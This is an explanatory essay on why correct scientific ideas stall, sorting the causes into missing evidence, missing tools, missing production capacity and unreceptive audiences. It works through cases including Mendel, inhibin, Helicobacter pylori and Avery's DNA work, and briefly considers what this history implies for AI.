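# Why correct discoveries stall: missing evidence, tools, production capacity or audience, and what the difference means for AI

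## Four things a correct idea may lack

Scientists and inventors sometimes state a correct idea years or decades before it changes what anybody does. Gregor Mendel, the usual example, reported his experiments on heredity in peas in 1865, but biologists didn't take up his results until about 35 years later. Here, *stall* means the period when a correct idea has been stated but has little or no effect on research or practice.

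In 1961 the sociologist Bernard Barber described how scientists resist discoveries. Mir and Ausloos (2025), in *Forsaking your own*, trace what followed. In 1972 the molecular biologist Gunther Stent called some discoveries "premature", meaning that no simple series of logical steps connects them to generally accepted knowledge. In 1980 Eugene Garfield, the founder of the Science Citation Index, began writing about *delayed recognition*, a long period of few citations followed by many. Anthony van Raan renamed such papers "sleeping beauties" in 2004, and the name stuck. These writers agree that such delays happen but differ a good deal on what the ideas lacked.

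### Ignored, rejected, or accepted and unused

While a correct idea is stalled, people may ignore it, reject it, or accept it but not use it. Discussions of neglected discoveries often don't distinguish between these three responses.

In 1934, Enrico Fermi's group thought it had made elements heavier than uranium. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the group might have split the nucleus instead. She was right, and Ernest Hook, in *Scientific Dissent*, counts her suggestion among the correct claims that other scientists ignored.

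Researchers rejected the idea of inhibin, a hormone from the sex glands that restrains part of the pituitary's output. J. C. Mottram and W. Cramer introduced the concept in 1923 after experiments on rats, and D. Roy McCullagh named the hormone in 1932. Some attempts to repeat the early experiments failed, and interest collapsed. Garfield (1990), in *More Delayed Recognition*, cites a specialist's history that calls 1940 to 1965 a period of denial that inhibin existed.

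Nobody seems to have doubted Thomas Anderson's 1951 technique for drying specimens so that they keep their three-dimensional shape under an electron microscope. Anderson showed the pictures at meetings in the United States and Europe, and he recalled that everyone knew of the method. But his colleagues were very slow to adopt it until the scanning electron microscope became practical more than a decade later. *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* (Works in Progress, 2023) recounts the similar history of green fluorescent protein. Osamu Shimomura's team reported finding the protein in a jellyfish in 1962, and Shimomura later admitted that he had known of no use for it. Biologists cloned it in 1992, Martin Chalfie then showed that it could mark gene activity in living organisms, and it is now a routine tool.

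Hook gives a longer list of what can happen to a new claim. Colleagues may accept it at once, accept it slowly as others repeat the work, ignore it, reject it, or keep disputing it. Every item concerns belief, so a method like Anderson's, which people believed in but did not use, would count as an immediate success.

Citation counts cannot distinguish the three outcomes either, since a paper may go uncited because nobody has read it or because nobody yet has a use for it. An idea can even look stalled by its citations when it wasn't. Citations of Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what became principal components analysis, a way of summarising many variables in a few, surged only around 2002. By then, according to Works in Progress, every basic statistics course taught the method.

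Estimates of how common stalls are depend heavily on the definition. Garfield counted a paper as delayed if it had ten or fewer citations a year at age ten and at least ten times as many at age 20. About 20 of the roughly 750 most-cited papers in his database qualified. Glänzel and Garfield (2004), in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, searched 450,000 articles from 1980 and found 60 that had few citations for five years and many over the next 15, or 1.3 per 10,000. A 2015 study without fixed thresholds put the share at least a hundred times higher than van Raan's original estimate of about 0.01 percent. None of these counts can include correct ideas that are still stalled, so they are weak evidence of how many such ideas there are.

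### The four causes

To identify what a stalled idea lacked, one has to ask what would have let it take effect if somebody had supplied it. People's reaction to the idea doesn't settle this, because the same reaction can have different causes. Researchers rejected inhibin after failed replications, which is a problem of evidence, while other ideas have been rejected because they offended settled opinion. Four answers recur, but no single writer seems to have listed them all, so the division below combines several partial lists.

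| Cause | What is lacking | Test question | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Observations that would confirm the idea, or decide between it and its rivals | Would the observations have been enough? | Inhibin, before direct evidence began to build up around 1965 |
| Missing tools | Instruments, techniques or computing power needed to test or apply the idea | Would the instrument or technique have been enough? | Anderson's drying method, before scanning electron microscopes |
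| Missing production capacity | A way to make a thing that works in one example in the quantity, quality or at the cost that use requires | Would an ample, good and cheap supply have been enough? | Penicillin, when there was too little to save the first patient |
| Unreceptive audience | People who have seen the idea, can use it, believe it and have a reason to act on it | Would a different response from those people have been enough? | Raymond Ahlquist's 1948 theory of how adrenaline acts |

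The *binding constraint* is the missing thing that would have ended the stall if it had been supplied while everything else stayed as it was at the time. Penicillin shows why production needs its own row. The first purification apparatus made too little of the drug, and AI Impacts' *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* lists that apparatus among several first versions that barely worked.

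Missing evidence and missing tools are the hardest pair to tell apart, because evidence is often missing for lack of an instrument. In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics might be an incomplete description of reality. John Bell worked out in 1964 which measurements could settle the question, but the equipment used in the 1970s was unreliable, and convincing experiments became possible only with the better lasers of the early 1980s. The main obstacle was therefore a lack of tools. The results went against Einstein's proposed remedy, "hidden variables", so the 1935 paper is an example of a question that stalled more than of a correct idea that did. Strictly speaking, an idea lacks evidence, rather than tools, when people could have made the observation with the equipment they had but did not.

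The audience row covers both claims that never reached their readers, such as those in an obscure journal, and claims that readers heard but did not believe, as when doctors at first doubted that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. By his own account, Ahlquist's paper met disbelief. One journal rejected it, it lost a prize competition, and it got into print through a friendship with a prominent physiologist. Garfield quotes Ahlquist's explanation that the concept did not fit ideas about adrenaline that had been developing since 1890. The paper averaged eight citations a year until 1958 and received 134 in 1967, which is consistent with a long delay but does not show what caused it, and Ahlquist is not a neutral witness to why his own paper was neglected.

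### Where the division comes from

Garfield writes that delayed recognition may reflect a scientific community's resistance to unorthodox concepts, or that a method may "hibernate" until somebody removes a critical technical limit, then suddenly become popular. These explanations correspond to an unreceptive audience and missing tools in the table. Garfield does not include missing evidence in this general statement, although the inhibin case is an example of it.

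The only case of missing production capacity is a guess about one paper. In 1946 Otto Bessey, Oliver Lowry and M. J. Brock published a way to measure the enzyme alkaline phosphatase in blood serum. The method needed a chemical that the manufacturer Eastman stopped making after the war. Lowry suggested to the head of Sigma, a young company, that it make the chemical instead, and Sigma produced a more stable version. The paper received 11 citations in 1955 and 123 in 1976. Garfield wondered whether the lack of a good, stable supply had held the method back, but the guess is hard to check because he did not know when Sigma had begun production.

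A later and more systematic attempt is that of Gorry and El Aichouchi (2019), in *Delayed Recognition in Science*. They searched citation records for papers with long delays, in fields from oncology to solid-state chemistry. For some of these they also reconstructed the history and interviewed researchers who had begun citing the paper around the time its citations took off. The papers dated from 1927 to 1988 and "woke" between 1978 and 2010. Several causes emerged:

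- An unresolved scientific or ethical controversy held some papers back until the field reached consensus. Charles Dotter's 1964 paper, a founding work of interventional radiology, may be of this kind: *Charles Dotter & the birth of Interventional Radiology* describes it as poorly cited until 1979, after a "restless" sleep.
- Other papers contained an unproven hypothesis, and citations came with experimental proof.
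- In some applied fields a paper became relevant again only once industry had an application for it. *Paul Hagenmüller's contribution to solid state chemistry* identifies seven delayed papers by one French chemist, published between 1965 and 1985. Most concern layered oxides and the movement of sodium in and out of solids, which is the chemistry of sodium batteries.
- Poor visibility accounted for others, through little-known journals or the isolation of Eastern scientists from Western ones. Publication in a language other than English was not necessarily to blame.

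The list also includes work that fell between two disciplines. Most of its entries concern a missing audience, while the unproven hypothesis concerns missing evidence. "No industrial application yet" could mean either that nobody had a reason to act or that nobody could make the material well and cheaply enough. The list has no separate entries for missing tools or missing production capacity.

That omission matters because tools were prominent in a case the same two researchers had already studied. In 1971 the surgeon Judah Folkman proposed that tumours cannot grow beyond a tiny size without recruiting new blood vessels. El Aichouchi and Gorry (2018), in *Delayed recognition of Judah Folkman's hypothesis on tumor angiogenesis*, found that his paper drew 113 citations in its first 23 years and more than 6,000 by the end of 2015. Obscurity did not cause the delay, since the paper had appeared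 in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Many scientists were sceptical, and Folkman gave reasons in his own history of the field: there was no biological test for vessel growth, nobody could grow the cells that line blood vessels in the laboratory, and the molecules that control the process were unknown. Those gaps began to close in the 1980s, and by 1988 doctors had used the principle to treat a patient successfully. Citations still did not rise sharply until Folkman's laboratory reported a new inhibitor, angiostatin, in 1994. The label "unproven hypothesis" is fair, but it groups together a shortage of tools, a shortage of evidence and a good deal of disbelief.

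Production matters more when the idea is an invention. Jason Crawford argues in Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?* (2022) that an invention must meet two conditions. It must be technically possible, which depends on scientific foundations, components, materials and manufacturing techniques. It must also have a market, so someone must be able to make it at a price that others will pay. A proof of concept is not enough to meet either condition. Early light bulbs burned out too quickly to be useful, and early threshing machines broke down too often. When both conditions are met, the invention still takes time, depending on the amount of research effort, communication between researchers, the size of the market and social taboos.

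Components correspond to missing tools, while materials, manufacturing techniques and price correspond largely to missing production capacity. The audience appears as buyers and also as taboos, which slow an invention down. The model does not list missing evidence separately, perhaps because a working machine proves that the idea is correct. One weakness, raised by one of Crawford's readers, is that the model allows so many explanations that it could account for almost any delay.

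Crawford also asks a slightly different question, why nobody made an invention sooner, whereas a stall begins only when somebody has stated the idea. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that Brian Potter used the AI model Claude to examine a wide range of inventions and found that most could not have come much earlier. Powered flight became feasible in the late 1880s at the earliest, when engines had become light enough for their power, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. The stethoscope and general anaesthesia are among the exceptions that came very late. Potter's result suggests that technical limits account for much of the wait for inventions, but it is less informative about ideas that people had published and others did not take up.

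### Missing theory

A discovery can also stall because other scientists do not understand it, perhaps because they lack a theory. This fits the four causes badly, but Works in Progress lists it alongside missing tools and obscure publication. Mendel may be the clearest example. The geneticist Bentley Glass noted that in Mendel's time nobody knew what hereditary material was made of, or even that cell nuclei mattered in heredity, so scientists could not connect the regularities in Mendel's peas to a known physical basis.

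More crosses of the same kind would probably not have helped, so the evidence row is a poor fit. The readers may not have been closed-minded either. Strictly, they belong under "unreceptive audience" because they could not use the idea, but that label locates the problem in the readers, when no one alive could have supplied what they needed. The discoveries Stent called premature are hard to classify for the same reason, so blaming either the data or the audience for the delay is somewhat suspect.

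How much artificial intelligence could change may depend on why correct ideas stalled in the past. An AI that carries out plans itself, rather than only advising people, might put a correct idea to work without first persuading a sceptical profession. It would still need the instruments and factories, which suggests that such an AI could change more if past stalls were due mainly to unreceptive audiences than if they were due to missing physical capacity.

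## The view that the audience is at fault

Many writers on neglected discoveries blame the people who should have taken them up. In their view, the evidence and tools were often good enough, and the discoveries stalled because other scientists overlooked them, dismissed them or gave priority to other work.

### Why scientists might resist a good idea

Bernard Barber's 1961 paper is the usual starting point. Barber complained in its subtitle that resistance from scientists themselves had received less scrutiny than religious and ideological resistance. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg was still citing the paper in *resistance to scientific discovery* (2004), a letter to another researcher. Mir and Ausloos pick out three of Barber's reasons for resistance: the idea goes against the science then in fashion, the discoverer works in a different specialism, or the discoverer has low standing in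 the profession. Barber also mentioned religious belief, fixed ideas about method, rival schools, and the reluctance of older scientists to learn from younger ones.

Barber cites a paper by the eminent physicist Lord Rayleigh that reached a committee of the British Association without his name on it. The committee rejected it as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who wrote it. The evidence in the paper was the same both times, so the fault must have been with the readers. This is only an anecdote, though, and more systematic work suggests a weaker effect. According to Mir and Ausloos, the sociologist Stephen Cole found in 1970 that a paper's quality determined its reception, although the author's reputation affected how readily others accepted it.

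Friedrich Miescher discovered DNA in 1869, but biologists did not generally appreciate its importance until some 75 years later. According to Stent's *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery*, the biochemist Erwin Chargaff blamed the delay on a lack of publicity, because Miescher was "one of the quiet in the land" and science had no publicity machines at the time. Others have said much the same of Mendel, who worked in an out-of-the-way monastery, and of Oswald Avery, the self-effacing bacteriologist who identified DNA as the hereditary material in 1944.

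Stent thought this explanation was wrong, and Avery's case supports him, because geneticists discussed the result widely and still did not build on it. Miescher is also a poor example of it, because he had found a substance without showing what it did. More publicity would mainly have told people about a chemical with no known function. Prominence also does not guarantee attention. Garfield was well known and ran his own magazine, yet Mir and Ausloos found that other researchers cited his first article on delayed recognition only ten times in its first 25 years.

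Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986), in *Postmature scientific discovery?*, give a broader list of obstacles, including an obscure discoverer, an obscure place of publication, conflict with religious or political doctrine, a poor connection to accepted knowledge, and barriers between specialised disciplines. Lederberg had experienced disciplinary barriers himself. In 1946 he and Edward Tatum showed that bacteria can recombine their genes, a form of sex. He and the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman argue that somebody could have shown this decades earlier.

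Bacteriologists had assumed since the 1870s that bacteria reproduce only by splitting, and classified them as "fission fungi". After Robert Koch introduced a simple way to grow pure cultures in 1881, they tended to attribute any report of variation to contamination, so careful scientists avoided the subject. Medical bacteriologists were interested in disease, while geneticists preferred larger organisms whose offspring were easy to inspect. The experiment was technically feasible by 1908, but the question fell outside both groups' interests.

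This is fairly good evidence that shared assumptions can delay research when the tools exist. The delay was not a stall, though, because nobody had yet made the discovery. The techniques of 1946 were also an obstacle, since they would have shown the effect in only about five percent of strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. An earlier search could easily have failed, and a failure would not have proved that bacteria have no sex. Lederberg could take the risk partly because he was a medical student and did not need a publishable thesis.

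### Four kinds of unreceptive audience

These obstacles call for different remedies, so it helps to divide the unreceptive audience according to what went wrong.

Some ideas stall because their potential audience never sees them. This should be the easiest kind of stall to end, since someone only has to find the work, translate it if necessary and show it to readers who can judge it. This is probably what delayed the papers by Eastern scientists whom politics had cut off from Western colleagues.

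Others saw the idea but could not use it, which is how Hook describes most geneticists' response to Avery. They studied higher organisms and had no training in biochemistry, so they could not evaluate the objection that a little protein might have contaminated Avery's samples, and they could do little with the finding even if it was right. A collaborator who knew both fields, or a result in terms that geneticists already worked with, might have ended a stall like this. A collaborator cannot help if nobody alive has the missing knowledge, as was the case with the physical basis of Mendel's ratios.

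People who blame the audience usually mean that it didn't believe the discovery, and disbelief is the hardest audience problem to diagnose. If the doubters had good reasons, better evidence would have ended the stall, so the cause was missing evidence. The audience is at fault only if the evidence already available should have convinced a fair-minded specialist. In that case, more data of the same sort may achieve little, and the idea has to wait until respected figures change their minds or others replace them.

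Finally, people may believe an idea but have no reason to act on it. A surgeon may earn a living from the old treatment, or a researcher may expect no credit for following up someone else's result. Relatedly, Zuckerman and Lederberg think risky problems fall mostly to scientists who are established enough to survive a failure or marginal enough to have little to lose. Further persuasion would not end such a stall, but money, career credit or a paying customer might.

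### *Helicobacter pylori* and stomach ulcers

People who blame a stubborn audience usually cite the discovery that a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, causes most peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or duodenum. For most of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach acid. In *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, Van Der Weyden, Armstrong and Gregory (2005) recall the slogan "no acid, no ulcer" and the long arguments over which drugs and operations reduced acid best. Robin Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital in Western Australia, and Barry Marshall, a trainee physician there, shared the prize for showing that an infection was the cause.

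Other people had seen the bacteria long before Warren and Marshall. *Unidentified Curved Bacilli on Gastric Epithelium in Active Chronic Gastritis* (Warren and Marshall, 1983), a pair of letters to *The Lancet*, reviews the earlier sightings. In 1938 Doenges found spiral organisms in 43 percent of 242 stomachs at autopsy, but most of the tissue had decayed too far for a diagnosis. In 1940 two other researchers found them in 37 percent of 35 surgical specimens and took them for harmless opportunists that settle near ulcers. In 1954 E. D. Palmer found none in 1,140 biopsies, but had not used the silver stain that shows the bacteria clearly. Palmer concluded that earlier workers had seen contaminants from the mouth, and after that hardly anyone mentioned the bacteria.

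At this stage, the main thing missing was evidence. Palmer could have obtained some of it with a silver stain, but pathologists rarely saw well-preserved stomach lining before 1970, according to Warren's Nobel lecture, *Helicobacter* (2005). The flexible endoscope, a tube for looking into the stomach and taking samples, later made fresh tissue easy to get. The ulcer theory had hardly begun to stall, because by Marshall and Warren's account nobody had seriously considered a bacterial cause.

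In 1983, Warren reported finding small curved bacteria in 135 biopsy specimens over three years. They were almost always present where the stomach lining was actively inflamed (active gastritis) and rare where there was no inflammation. He called their clinical significance uncertain. Marshall added that they had not been proven to cause disease, and suggested only that they might play a part in ulcers and stomach cancer. Readers who were not yet convinced in June 1983 that the bacteria caused disease therefore agreed with Warren and Marshall.

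Marshall and Warren next studied 100 patients who had come to the hospital for endoscopy, and published the results as *Unidentified Curved Bacilli in the Stomach of Patients with Gastritis* (1984). The laboratory had been discarding its culture plates after two days, and the bacteria grew only when staff left a plate in the incubator over the Easter holiday of 1982. Separate departments coded the findings, and nobody saw a patient's complete results until the statistician had all the data. The bacteria turned up in 38 of the 40 patients with active inflammation and in 2 of the 31 with none. According to Van Der Weyden and colleagues, all the patients with duodenal ulcers and 80 percent of those with stomach ulcers had the bacteria.

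A reasonable specialist could still have doubted that the bacteria caused ulcers, since they might have settled in tissue that was already inflamed. Of the 100 patients, 58 carried the bacteria and only 31 had ulcers, so at least 27 carriers had no ulcer. The bacteria were not especially common at the edges of stomach ulcers, and their presence did not correlate with abdominal pain. But a lasting infection would explain why ulcers so often came back after acid-reducing drugs had healed them. The one ulcer drug that seemed to reduce relapses, a bismuth compound, also killed the bacteria. Marshall and Warren thought a causal link to ulcers probable but wrote that a study of this kind could not prove it.

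Marshall and Warren also met resistance. The Gastroenterological Society of Australia turned down a summary of their early results for its annual conference. Ian Munro, the editor of *The Lancet*, had trouble finding reviewers who agreed that their 1984 paper was important. But Munro wanted to publish it, and it appeared about five months after they submitted it, which is not a long delay. The Lasker Foundation's *Gut feeling* reports that almost nobody else shared their conviction that the bacterium caused ulcers. In 1984, however, they had not yet proved that it did.

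Marshall tried to supply some of the evidence by experimenting on himself, because he had failed to produce the disease in animals and did not want to put another person at risk. *Please Drink Responsibly*, an interview with Marshall (Winter, 2017), dates the experiment to late July 1984. Van Der Weyden and colleagues suggest that he was partly motivated by frustration with *The Lancet*, but if Winter's date is right, the journal had already published the paper by then.

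A colleague first took a sample of Marshall's stomach lining, which was normal. Marshall then swallowed about a billion bacteria from a pure culture. He felt well for five days, then developed bad breath, morning nausea and vomiting. The vomit contained no acid. A second sample on the tenth day showed severe inflammation and many bacteria. *Attempt to fulfil Koch's postulates for pyloric Campylobacter* (1985) reports that the inflammation had largely gone by the fourteenth day. Koch's postulates are a traditional test of whether a microbe causes a disease. The microbe must occur in patients, grow in pure culture, produce the disease in a healthy host and be found again in that host.

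The experiment answered the serious objection that the bacteria could only colonize damaged tissue, because in at least one person they had inflamed a healthy stomach. It did not show that they cause ulcers, because Marshall never developed one, and his illness lasted two weeks, whereas ulcer patients have inflammation for years. The 1985 paper only proposed that the acute illness may become chronic and make ulcers more likely. Some years later, *Helicobacter pylori in peptic ulcer*, a review, was still examining whether anyone had met Koch's postulates for ulcers.

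Some further evidence supported the acute illness. Marshall (2014), in *Helicobacter pylori*, recalls that an editor of *The Lancet* connected the illness with a puzzling sickness that had spread among volunteers in stomach-acid studies, apparently through contaminated equipment. In 1987 two researchers in New Zealand reported that another deliberate infection had also caused gastritis.

Testing whether the bacteria caused ulcers required treatment trials. If they did, patients who lost them should stop relapsing. Marshall had moved to Fremantle Hospital, where he and his colleagues found that bismuth cleared the infection but that it came back unless they added an antibiotic, metronidazole. In 1988 Marshall, Warren and others published a double-blind trial in 100 patients with duodenal ulcers. Within a year of healing, ulcers returned in 84 percent of the patients who still had the bacteria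 and in 21 percent of those who had lost them. Because these groups were defined by whether treatment had cleared the bacteria, the comparison is a little weaker than one between the randomised groups, but the difference is very large.

Marshall recalls that journals did not allow the word "cure" in articles about duodenal ulcers until about 1990, and that mainstream American journals took almost a decade after his 1985 paper to accept the theory as proven. The nearest thing to official acceptance came in February 1994, when an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection.

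The stall lasted a little under eleven years from the first letters, and roughly half of that passed before the 1988 trial. Hook thinks the early scepticism was defensible, and that seems right for the years before the trial. The years after it are harder to excuse, although researchers spent some of that time repeating the result, which doctors should want before they change a standard treatment.

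A better argument for blaming the audience is that disbelief slowed the work of collecting evidence. More gastroenterologists might have run trials in 1985 if they had taken the idea seriously. This is plausible but hard to check, and the people closest to the work were quite receptive. Marshall's colleagues in Perth supplied the biopsies, and the hospital's microbiologists provided staff and materials for free.

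### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Single cases can't show how much resistance there is in general. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. The lecture slides *Obstructions to new ideas* offer as a possible reason that a scientist's picture of the field matures early, perhaps by the age of 30, so later ideas fall outside it and the scientist tends to reject them.

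The simplest version of this view, that established scientists accept revolutionary theories more slowly than newcomers do, has little support. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) note that researchers have tested this several times and mostly found that it isn't true. The three economists instead studied ordinary research, looking at what happens to a field after a leading figure dies.

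They began with 12,935 elite American life scientists, chosen for their funding, citations, patents, prizes and membership of national academies. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. To define a scientist's subfields, the economists took each paper the scientist had published as senior author in the last five years of life, then used PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, to find articles on similar topics. PubMed matches articles by their words and subject headings rather than by citations. This gave 3,076 subfields.

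The comparison group was 31,142 subfields around similar papers by 5,809 elite scientists who were still alive. The papers matched on journal, year, number of authors and citations, and the scientists were close in age. The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in a subfield after a death with the change over the same years in the matched subfields. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as the general growth of science, cancels out.

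| Papers in the subfield after the death | Change relative to matched subfields |
|---|---|
| By the dead scientist's former collaborators | −20.7% |
| By everybody else | +8.6% |
| By everybody else, among the most-cited 1% of papers | about +38% |
| All authors together | +5.2%, not clearly different from zero |

The counts leave out the dead scientist's own papers. The effects grew over time, and after five years the extra papers by non-collaborators fully offset the drop in collaborators' papers. Most of the extra papers came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield. They worked on its central questions but tended not to cite its existing literature, and drew on more recent ideas from elsewhere.

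Leading scientists seem rarely to have kept rivals out through control of money and journals, which Azoulay and colleagues had expected they might do. Only three of the 452 had sat on a funding panel of the National Institutes of Health in their last five years, and another three had edited a journal. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge a dominant figure. Their work in the field increased by about 13 percent after the death of a scientist with above-median citations and by about 4 percent after other deaths. Surviving collaborators may also have kept newcomers out, since entry was weaker where more collaborators sat on funding panels or wrote editorials. The economists caution that these comparisons between kinds of scientist and field show only correlations, and many of the differences are statistically weak.

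If this reading is right, the outsiders are an example of people with no reason to act. Their ideas were worth pursuing, judging by later citations, but the likely reward was too small while the leading scientist was alive.

The study is good evidence that prominent scientists affect who works on what, but much weaker evidence that they hold back correct ideas. Azoulay and colleagues counted papers, grants and citations, which don't measure whether a claim is true. The new papers generally did not overturn what the subfield believed. The newcomers published no more in total than before, so they had moved their effort from other subjects, and whatever they would have discovered there was lost or delayed. Azoulay and colleagues decline to say whether science as a whole gained. They also warn against applying the result outside the academic life sciences, particularly to fields that depend on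 expensive shared equipment.

The timing is also a problem. The newcomers drew on recent work, so many of their ideas may not have existed for long before the death. To show that the leading scientist's presence had caused a stall, Azoulay and colleagues would have needed to trace a particular idea that was stated while the scientist was alive and spread only afterwards, and they did not do this.

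## The view that evidence was missing, or the tools to obtain it

Some ideas stall because nobody can yet test them or connect them to what scientists already know. If that is the usual cause, the people who ignored these ideas were mostly right to work on something else, and more open-mindedness would not have ended the stalls much sooner.

### When neglect is reasonable

Stent called a discovery premature if no simple logical link connected it to accepted knowledge. He wanted a test that people could apply without hindsight, because calling a discovery "ahead of its time" explains nothing if the only evidence is that people ignored it. In 1972 he therefore applied the test to a claim that was still open. Some psychologists had reported that a trained animal's memory of a task could pass to an untrained animal through an injection of tissue extract. Few neurophysiologists bothered to check,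 and Stent thought this sensible. He reasoned that even a true result would have led nowhere, because nobody could see how a brain would store experience in such molecules. The experiments had also proved hard to repeat.

The chemist Michael Polanyi defended this kind of neglect although he had suffered from it. Between 1914 and 1916 he published a theory of adsorption, the process by which gas molecules stick to a solid surface. He assumed that the pull on a molecule depends only on its position, not on the other gas molecules around it. According to Stent, Polanyi had strong experimental evidence for the theory. But physicists had just discovered how much of the structure of matter depends on electrical forces. The pull of a surface seemed certain to be electrical too, which meant the gas molecules should have affected one another. The leading authorities thought the theory ridiculous.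 Polanyi believed that defending it any longer would have ended his career if he had not also published more acceptable work.

Half a century later, Polanyi concluded that nobody could have avoided the mistake. He argued that scientists need a generally accepted view of how nature works because they do research jointly. In his view, they must presume that evidence against this view is invalid, and disregard it even when they can't explain it, in the hope that it will prove false or irrelevant.

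The argument is somewhat more credible because the rule Polanyi was defending had been used to reject his own theory. But the presumption against his theory outlasted the reasons for it. In the 1930s, quantum mechanics led to a new theory of the forces between molecules, which made his assumption conceivable. Other scientists still did not rediscover his work until the 1950s, which Stent attributes to the authorities having dismissed it too thoroughly. The rejection was probably reasonable in 1916, when Polanyi had the data but no theory of forces to explain them, but the audience seems to have been at fault for the last 20 years or so of the stall.

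Hook turns Polanyi's argument into general advice. He was replying in 2021 to Henry Bauer, who had complained that science automatically dismisses minority views, and he goes through Bauer's examples:

- Linus Pauling, a great chemist, claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic tested this and found no benefit.
- Martin Fleischmann announced nuclear fusion at ordinary temperatures, and almost nobody could reproduce it.
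- Peter Duesberg denied that HIV causes AIDS. The South African government followed his advice, which Hook says led to more than 300,000 avoidable deaths.

Hook thinks scientists should ignore or reject a premature claim until a different kind of work supports it, because otherwise cranks and blunders would overwhelm them. He accepts that they will sometimes neglect a correct claim, such as Noddack's suggestion of nuclear fission, and thinks this is unavoidable. He expects the proponent to connect the claim to accepted knowledge, or to find out why other people cannot repeat the result.

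How much science loses by neglecting implausible claims depends on how many correct claims scientists neglect for every wrong one, and Hook does not estimate this ratio. His best examples are not really cases of neglect, since many laboratories tried to reproduce cold fusion and the Mayo Clinic ran a trial of vitamin C. These cases support testing an implausible claim when a test is available, which is a more generous rule than Polanyi's. Neglect is easier to defend when no available test would settle the matter, and Stent thought this was nearly true of Avery's discovery of the role of DNA.

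### What Avery's group found

Avery worked on the pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia. Virulent strains have a sugar capsule and form smooth colonies. Strains that have lost the capsule are harmless and form rough colonies. In 1928 the British researcher Fred Griffith injected mice with live rough bacteria descended from Type II and heat-killed smooth Type III bacteria. Many of the mice died, and their blood contained live Type III bacteria. Something in the dead cells had "transformed" the living ones, whose descendants kept the new capsule.

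In *Studies on the Chemical Nature of the Substance Inducing Transformation of Pneumococcal Types* (1944), Avery, MacLeod and McCarty set out to identify the substance that changes one type of pneumococcus into another. They grew Type III bacteria in batches of up to 75 litres, killed them with heat and made an extract. They removed protein with chloroform and destroyed the capsule sugars with an enzyme. When they added alcohol, the active material separated as fibres that wound around the stirring rod. A batch produced 10 to 25 milligrams. To test the material, they added a little to a tube of live rough bacteria. Rough cells clump and sink in the test fluid, while transformed cells spread through it, so a cloudy tube was a first sign of transformation.

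Several kinds of evidence suggested that the material was DNA:

- The ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus averaged 1.67, and the calculated figure for DNA was 1.69. Protein contains nitrogen but little phosphorus, so much contamination would have raised the ratio.
- Two enzymes that digest protein did not affect the activity, and neither did one that digests RNA, a related nucleic acid. Of the cruder enzyme preparations, only those that broke down known samples of DNA destroyed it.
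- Dog serum contains an enzyme that breaks down DNA and stops working after half an hour at 60°C, while the enzyme in rabbit serum stops only at 65°C. Each serum lost its power to destroy the transforming substance at the same temperature.
- As little as 0.003 micrograms could transform bacteria, a concentration of one part in 600 million.

The transformed bacteria also produced far more of the active substance than the researchers had added, so the cells must have been copying it, as one would expect of a gene. In a 1943 letter to his brother, Avery wrote that the substance "may be a gene". In print, he and his colleagues were more careful and allowed that a minute amount of some other substance, attached to the DNA, might be responsible.

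### Why DNA seemed an unlikely gene

Genes have a vast range of precise effects, so chemists expected them to be made of something that comes in many forms, as proteins clearly do. DNA contains only four kinds of base, and the biochemist Phoebus Levene had proposed, in his tetranucleotide hypothesis, that they occur in equal amounts in a regular, repeating order. If he was right, all DNA was much the same, like starch, and could hardly carry different messages. Max Delbrück, a physicist who had become a leading geneticist, called DNA "so stupid a substance", according to Works in Progress' *How we learned what genes are made of*. Even Avery's group used the tetranucleotide formula to calculate the 1.69 ratio.

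Other results seemed to favour protein. Biologists widely assumed that viruses were similar to genes, and in 1936 Wendell Stanley reported that the active part of the tobacco mosaic virus was a protein. Cobb (2016), in *A Speculative History of DNA*, notes that Stanley shared a Nobel Prize in 1946 for work that included this mistaken claim.

Alfred Mirsky, a colleague of Avery's at the Rockefeller Institute, raised the main technical objection, that a trace of protein might be causing the transformation. Stegenga (2011), in *The Chemical Characterization of the Gene*, explains why this was hard to refute. The chemical tests could miss protein that made up as much as 5 percent of a sample, and the digesting enzymes might not reach protein wrapped in nucleic acid. Greater purity would not have helped much either, because even if only 0.01 percent of the smallest effective dose was protein,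 the dose still contained over three million protein molecules of ordinary size.

It was also unclear whether the result had anything to do with heredity in general. Not everyone accepted that bacteria had genes until Lederberg and Tatum's 1946 experiment.

Chargaff, of Columbia University, read the 1944 paper and moved almost his whole laboratory to the study of nucleic acids. He measured the amounts of the four bases in DNA from different species. By 1951 he had shown that the proportions were not equal and that they varied from one species to another, which ruled out the tetranucleotide hypothesis. He also found that adenine always matched thymine in amount, and cytosine matched guanine.

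Chargaff had removed the main reason for thinking that DNA could not carry information, though he had not shown that it does. Avery's group had estimated a molecular weight of about 500,000 for their DNA, which is roughly 1,500 bases. A chain that repeats the same four bases in the same order can carry almost no information. If the bases can come in any order, there are 4 to the power of 1,500 possible chains of that length, a number with about 900 digits.

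Hershey and Chase (1952), in *Independent Functions of Viral Protein and Nucleic Acid in Growth of Bacteriophage*, studied the question using viruses that infect bacteria and consist almost entirely of protein and DNA. The protein contains sulfur but almost no phosphorus, while the DNA contains phosphorus but no sulfur, so radioactive sulfur and phosphorus can label them separately. Hershey and Chase let labelled viruses attach to bacteria, then shook the mixture in a kitchen blender to tear off whatever remained on the surface. This removed 75 percent of the sulfur but only 15 percent of the phosphorus, and the bacteria still produced new viruses. The new viruses contained less than 1 percent of the original sulfur and at least 30 percent of the original phosphorus.

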